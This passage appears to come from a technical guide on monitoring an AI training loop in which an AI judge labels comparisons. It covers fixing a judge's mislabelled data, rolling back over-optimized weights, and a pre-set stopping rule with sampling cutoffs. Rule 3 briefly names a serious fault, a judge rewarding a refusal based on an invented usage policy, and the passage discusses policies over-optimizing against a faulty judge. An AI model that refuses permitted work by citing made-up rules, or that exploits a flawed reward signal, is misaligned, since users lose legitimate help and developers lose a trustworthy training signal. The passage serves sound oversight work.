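In the earlier example, the judge is wrong on 75% of the 2,000 comparisons between a confident and a cautious answer. Having people relabel them all at $5 each would cost $10,000. Deleting them costs nothing, but the policy then learns nothing about those answers. Reversing every label would reduce the errors from 1,500 to 500. But if the judge had always picked the confident answer, the policy would learn from the reversed labels that people always prefer the cautious one, when they prefer it only 75%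 of the time. If human labels are too expensive, giving each cautious answer a 75% chance of being preferred in its label would be a better approximation, although it ignores the differences between comparisons.

Correcting the labels may not be enough, because the selector and policy have already learned from the faulty ones. The developer should restore both to versions from before the fault rather than continue training the current ones. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that kept training from over-optimized weights never recovered.

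### A stopping rule fixed in advance

Developers who set the limits after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to continue. This is an invented example of a rule written before the first round, for a loop whose developers accept a judge error rate of up to 20%:

1. In every round, people check 500 random comparisons from those the judge labelled. With 83 or fewer judge errors, training continues. With 119 or more, it pauses.
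2. With 84 to 118 errors, people check another 500. Training pauses if the judge is wrong on more than 200 of the 1,000.
3. Training also pauses if people confirm even one case of a listed serious fault, such as a judge that rewards a refusal based on an invented usage policy. The developer then searches the whole pool for similar cases.
4. People compare the new policy with the previous round's on 500 random prompts, with ties counted as half a win. If the new policy wins 228 or fewer, the developer restores the previous one. If it wins fewer than 272 in two consecutive rounds, training ends.
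5. After a pause, training resumes only when the revised loop passes on a new sample. After two failed attempts, it ends.

The cutoffs in the first step are the points at which the 95% interval lies entirely below or above 20%. A judge with a true error rate of 15% would pass immediately about 86% of the time and otherwise need the second sample. A judge at 25% would almost never pass immediately. A serious fault that affects 0.5% of comparisons has a 92% chance of appearing in the first 500 checks, but one that affects 0.1% has only a 39% chance, so faults that rare need targeted checks as well.

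The fourth step catches drift that can occur even when the judge's error rate is acceptable. It can also reject a policy by chance. If the new policy is exactly as good as the previous one, the rule has about a 3% chance of restoring the previous one in each round, and about a 15% chance of doing so at least once in six rounds. This mistake does little harm, since the two policies are equally good. The whole rule needs at least 1,000 human labels per round, or about $5,000 at $5 each, and developers who can't afford that should run fewer rounds instead of making the checks smaller.
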